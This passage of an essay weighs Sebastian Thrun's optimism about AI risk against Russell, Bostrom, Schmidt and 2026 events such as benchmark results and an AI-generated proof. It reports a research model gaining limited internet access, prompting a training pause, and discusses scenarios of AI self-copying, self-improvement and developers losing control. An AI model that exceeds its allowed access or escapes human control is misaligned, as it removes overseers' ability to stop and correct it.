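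There is a good case for waiting, because lawmakers who act early have to guess what the technology will become. A law written around the AI of 2017 would have dealt mostly with cars and skin images and barely covered chatbots. Russell partly agrees, saying that nobody had a clear idea of what effective regulation would look like when Europe was drafting its AI Act. But to address this, he wants a few firm prohibitions, such as banning AI from copying itself without permission or advising terrorists on biological weapons. He would also allow general AI only after its developers had convinced scientists that it was safe and the public had broadly accepted it.

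Much of what Thrun wants to protect would survive this. Russell points out that many of AI's promised benefits don't require general AI, and gives the example of software that predicts the shapes of proteins. Thrun's skin cancer program and self-driving cars don't require it either. The main loss would be the attempt to build general AI.

As an example of the benefits of light regulation, Thrun told Heuer that drones in Ukraine are effectively unregulated and that the result is massive innovation. This is true, but the innovation is largely in weapons, and Russell said in the film that autonomous weapons were what kept him awake. Waiting for clear abuse also assumes that the danger comes from someone misusing the technology, but there is no such person in Bostrom's scenario.

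Bostrom has since given Thrun's impatience some support. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence could cure aging and give them about 1,400. On these assumptions, launching it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

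Bostrom also warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good. However, his calculation counts only people alive today, not the future generations whose loss is a large part of what makes a risk existential. In many of his cases, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full use. Thrun wants speed because he thinks the danger is small, whereas Bostrom is willing to consider it even if the danger is large.

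Thrun trusts liability to deal with harm that does occur, and told Heuer that it "ties together the company's success with its actions". Its main advantage over detailed rules is that it leaves safety judgments to the company, and Waymo knows far more about its cars than any official does. Thrun named Cruise as another company that liability keeps careful. Yet after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, California's regulators took Cruise off the road within weeks, long before any court could have reached a verdict.

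Liability also deters less as the possible harm grows, because a company can't lose more than it has. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Imagine a company worth $100 billion whose AI has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $1 billion, because it can lose at most the $100 billion it is worth. The company would have a financial reason to refuse a $2 billion safety measure that removed the whole risk.

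No insurer could cover $10 trillion either. This weakens the case a defender of liability could make for mandatory insurance, which is that an insurer with more money at stake would check these companies' work. Courts could instead impose very large penalties for small accidents that might easily have been large ones, so that companies pay for the risk while they still can. That would help with any danger that causes small accidents before a large one.

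## Did his view change after large language models arrived?

Thrun now credits AI with much more than he did in 2017, but he sounds as calm about it as ever. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he has talked mostly about work, robots and business. He came closest to discussing existential risk in March 2025, in a short exchange about the ethics of invention, but he was worried about misuse rather than people losing control of AI.

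### A discovery by accident

Thrun's fullest remarks on large language models are in his interview with Heuer, which was published in February 2026 but must have been recorded in 2025, since he refers to that year as "today". He was advising managers to play with AI, and Heuer asked for an example of when this had been useful. Thrun replied, "AI stumbled across large language models." He said that when the models first came out, nobody understood that they could write software or speak Italian, and people discovered by chance that they were good coders.

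His dates are slightly off, but the ability to code did emerge by accident. Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) that GPT-3, released in 2020, could write simple programs although nobody had trained it specifically for that. GitHub was already selling a coding assistant by the time ChatGPT appeared.

This is awkward for Thrun, who calls runaway AI remote. In 2017 he argued from what AI systems could and couldn't do, and he now says that the people building them didn't know. The same fact alarmed the Future of Life Institute, whose open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) warned of a race toward "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". Thrun can fairly reply that this particular surprise was a pleasant one, and he thinks it had made software engineers twice as good by 2025, but experts still failed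 to predict it.

It is unclear whether Thrun's German interview with the fund manager Hendrik Leber was an early reaction to ChatGPT. ERGO introduced it in 2023 with a remark by Microsoft's chief executive about OpenAI, which suggests that it was, but ERGO gives no recording date, so Thrun may have been speaking before ChatGPT existed. The headline, "Computers are learning to program themselves," doesn't show that he meant large language models, because he has described ordinary machine learning in similar terms for years.

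### Enhancement and replacement

Thrun still says that AI enhances people. He told Heuer that farm machinery "does not really replace people but enhances them", and that AI works the same way. He had already compared AI to the agricultural revolution when he spoke to Görlach in about 2020, so he held this view before large language models arrived and kept it afterwards.

His forecasts have become dramatic, however. He expects AI to automate most human labor in the next ten years or so, because most of it is repetitive. That would be one of the fastest changes in the history of work. But in the same interview he says it is extreme to claim that AI will replace all human labor within three to five years, and that such talk leaves chief executives "like deer in the headlights".

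It's also hard to reconcile with his remark that AI rarely replaces people directly. He hopes that AI will let a manager in the tech industry look after 30 or 40 people, where the norm is seven. A company with 1,000 workers needs about 168 managers, in four layers, if each looks after seven people. If each can look after 35, it needs about 30 managers, in two layers. AI would enhance those 30, but the other 138 would need other work.

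Farming also lost jobs to machines, and most farmers' descendants moved into factories and offices. That worked out well because a tractor can't do office work. A system that can do many kinds of work might also be able to do the jobs people move into next, so Thrun's optimism about employment also depends partly on AI staying narrow. He advises workers to become generalists and to expect their jobs to be different in five years.

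In 2017 Thrun saw no real progress on creativity, but his newest company, Dulo, suggests that he has also become more hopeful about AI in creative work. Stanciuc reports that Dulo aims to enable "manufacturing at lightspeed". Designing a new machine is much less repetitive than screening X-rays, but Thrun has revealed too little about Dulo to show how much of the design he would leave to AI.

### "Everything that can be made will be made"

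Astro Teller, who set up Google X with Thrun and now runs it, rode with him in a Waymo car for The Moonshot Podcast's *Driving The Future* (2025). Near the end of the episode, Teller suggested that not everything that can be made should be made, and asked how far technologists are responsible for ensuring their creations are good for humanity. Thrun called the answer very simple. He said everything that can be made will be made, so whether it should be doesn't matter. He said "our job is not to stop making things" but to prevent their misuse. He wanted politicians and the public involved, and said he was an optimist.

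Just before this, he had said that almost nothing is technically impossible. If both claims are true, people will eventually build both general AI and the self-rewriting program that Chris Anderson described at TED. Preventing misuse wouldn't be enough, because nobody misuses anything in Anderson's scenario. Thrun was chatting with an old friend and may not have meant to imply any of this. But the implication is hard to reconcile with calling runaway AI remote, unless he thinks such a program is one of the few impossible things.

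The claim that everything will be made is doubtful. The Future of Life Institute lists human cloning and changes to the human germline, meaning DNA that children inherit, among the technologies that society has paused. Nobody is known to have cloned a person, 30 years after the birth of Dolly the sheep. But in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, despite a broad scientific consensus against doing so. These cases suggest that restraint can last for decades but that one determined person can break it. Training the most powerful AI takes enormous data centers, which are harder to hide than a fertility lab, but AI also has far more money behind it.

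In a June 2026 keynote at South Summit, a startup conference in Madrid, Thrun predicted that AI would automate a growing share of repetitive tasks and become a kind of infrastructure (The Standard CIO, 2026). He advised listeners not to protect themselves from the change. The key, he said, is that the tsunami of AI doesn't pass over you, "but that you surf the tsunami" (South Summit, 2026).

The tsunami is a strange image from someone who used to compare AI to a shovel, since people control shovels but not tsunamis. He was giving career advice, so it would be unfair to infer much from it. But Goudarzi (2023) had rejected the same comparison in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, writing that AI isn't a natural disaster like a tsunami and that if it is causing existential worry, then perhaps people should put the brakes on.

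### Open letters and missing questions

Heuer asked Thrun whether he worried about a backlash against AI, and Thrun answered that one of his big worries was Europe falling behind. Heuer didn't ask about extinction, so Thrun's not mentioning it in a business magazine means little. C-SPAN's hour-long interview *Sebastian Thrun, AI Pioneer & Tech Entrepreneur*, which the podcast site Metacast dates to February 2024, also covers the future of AI. Teller interviewed him again for The Moonshot Podcast's *Sebastian Thrun on Waymo's Early Days* (2025), whose subjects include the ethics of innovation.

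Open letters don't show whether Thrun's view changed either. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The printed letter lists only a small sample of its 27,565 signatories, including Elon Musk and Stuart Russell, so it can't show whether Thrun signed.

A signature would be weak evidence anyway. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook and later a prominent critic of extinction fears, signed the institute's 2015 open letter, which mainly asked for research on making AI robust and beneficial. Opposing a pause doesn't rule out concern about existential risk either. Eric Schmidt told the *Australian Financial Review* in April 2023 that he opposed a six-month pause because it would benefit China, and a month later he was publicly warning about existential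 risk.

The May 2023 statement was more pointed, calling in a single sentence for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi reports that more than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals signed it, including Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Sam Altman, whose attempt to build general AI Thrun had praised in 2018. In 2016, Schmidt and Thrun had found it reassuring that no researcher wants to be part of a dystopia. Altman and Hassabis surely don't want one, but they kept building AI even though they thought the danger serious enough to sign the statement.

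Goudarzi was skeptical of the statement, arguing that language models only predict text, make many errors and "aren't very good at innovating". Thrun would not share her doubts today, since he thinks AI is powerful and welcomes it.

### The 2017 premises in late 2026

At TED, Thrun said that every success in AI so far had been extremely specialized, citing a Go program that "can't even play chess." That no longer describes the field. One language model can write software, translate a contract and explain a chest X-ray report. In October 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced a test of this breadth, the Remote Labor Index. It gives AI agents real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5 percent. Anthropic reported in *Introducing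 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that its model Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent, though it still fell short on most projects.

His point about data has held up better, because language models need even more of it than the systems he was describing. He also still has a case about robots. In *Autonomous Driving Pioneer Says Autonomous Driving Nears Commercial Inflection*, zhangxinyue (2025) reports that Thrun told a Morgan Stanley investor conference in November 2025 that expectations for humanoid robots were too optimistic, and that open-ended tasks and dexterity remain extremely difficult for robots. These difficulties would slow any AI that needed to run factories without human help, though they would be less of an obstacle for one that could work through computers or persuade people to act for it.

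Thrun's test for general AI was whether it could invent something like special relativity. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (October 2026), by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, proves that two standard assumptions in computer science are false. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, according to a note by Vassilevska Williams on the write-up, and she and Alman simplified and strengthened it. One assumption concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. A good simple method takes time proportional to the square of the list's length. Researchers had assumed that no method could lower the exponent below 2 by any fixed amount, but the new one lowers it to 1.9992. The other assumption concerns finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, where the exponent drops from 3 to 2.9995.

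These gains are useless in practice. For a list of a million numbers, the smaller exponent would save about 1 percent of the time, even if the new method added no overhead. But computer scientists had used the assumptions for decades to argue that many other problems have no fast solution, and those arguments no longer have a basis.

This is not quite what Thrun had in mind, because people had already stated the problems precisely, while Einstein had to work out which of physicists' ideas about space and time to give up. A proof is also much easier to check than a new theory of nature. Still, experts had failed to find this result, and finding it took more than doing a repetitive task quickly. Thrun would need a stricter test today than in 2017 to say that general AI is in its infancy.

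His other premise was that people stay in charge, and the events of 2026 give it mixed support. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause supports Thrun because people were able to stop the work, but they did so only after the model had gained access.

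The self-driving car project that Thrun started at Google offers an older warning about how quickly people stop supervising a machine that usually works. Andrew Chatham, an early engineer on the project, describes on The Moonshot Podcast how the team lent cars to Google employees for their commutes. The cars drove themselves on the freeway, but the employees had to keep their hands near the wheel and pay attention. Although they knew that cameras were recording them, some fell asleep, others did their makeup, and one used something like two phones at once. The team ended the trial early and decided to build a car that needed no human backup. That was probably the right decision for a car, but it shows that a company may respond to poor supervision by removing the supervisor.

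None of this makes catastrophe likely by itself. Thrun thought general AI was far away because AI systems were narrow, and that reason mostly no longer applies. Whether a general AI would escape control is a separate question. Suppose, for illustration, that someone in 2017 thought general AI had a 10 percent chance of arriving in their lifetime and, if it arrived, a 5 percent chance of causing catastrophe. The overall risk would be 0.5 percent. If they now put the chance of arrival at 80 percent, the overall risk rises to 4 percent, even though they have learned nothing new about how dangerous general AI would be.

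Musk once worried that a machine asked to make people happy would keep everyone on a supply of dopamine, but a current language model can explain why people wouldn't want that. This makes a simple misunderstanding less likely, though it doesn't guarantee that a system will act on what it understands. Thrun hasn't said in these interviews which way he thinks the evidence points.

### Eric Schmidt's change of tone

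Schmidt, who wrote the 2016 *Fortune* article with Thrun, has become much more worried. At a *Wall Street Journal* event in London in May 2023, he said that AI poses an existential risk, which he defined loosely as many people being harmed or killed. His examples were systems that find unknown security holes in software or discover new kinds of biology, and he feared that evil people would misuse them. That was still close to Thrun's concern about abuse. But in December 2024 Schmidt told ABC News that people should seriously think about unplugging a system once it can improve itself, which is the scenario Anderson had put to Thrun.

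Schmidt went further in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he wrote with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They describe how a developer could use thousands of AI systems to research better AI, faster than people could follow, and might lose control of the result. They expect rival states to deter each other from trying this by threatening to sabotage the data centers. They also want governments to keep the most dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists, partly by protecting the files that contain a trained model.

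Their proposals are very different from the 2016 article, which expressed the hope that shared code would help to control AI. Thrun has stayed closer to that position. He told Heuer that there are "luckily" many open-source foundation models that companies can simply copy. He also wants Europe to start a Manhattan Project for AI, while Schmidt and his co-authors warn that an American one aimed at superintelligence would provoke rivals. The two projects differ, since Thrun mainly wants Europe to catch up, but he sees an opportunity in what Schmidt now considers a race.

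Schmidt's change of view doesn't prove Thrun wrong. Schmidt led a US government commission on AI and national security from 2018 to 2021, which would encourage anyone to think of AI as a weapon, and he has invested in military drones. Thrun spent much of the same period working on air taxis and call centers. But Schmidt has at least said what he would do about a machine that improves itself.
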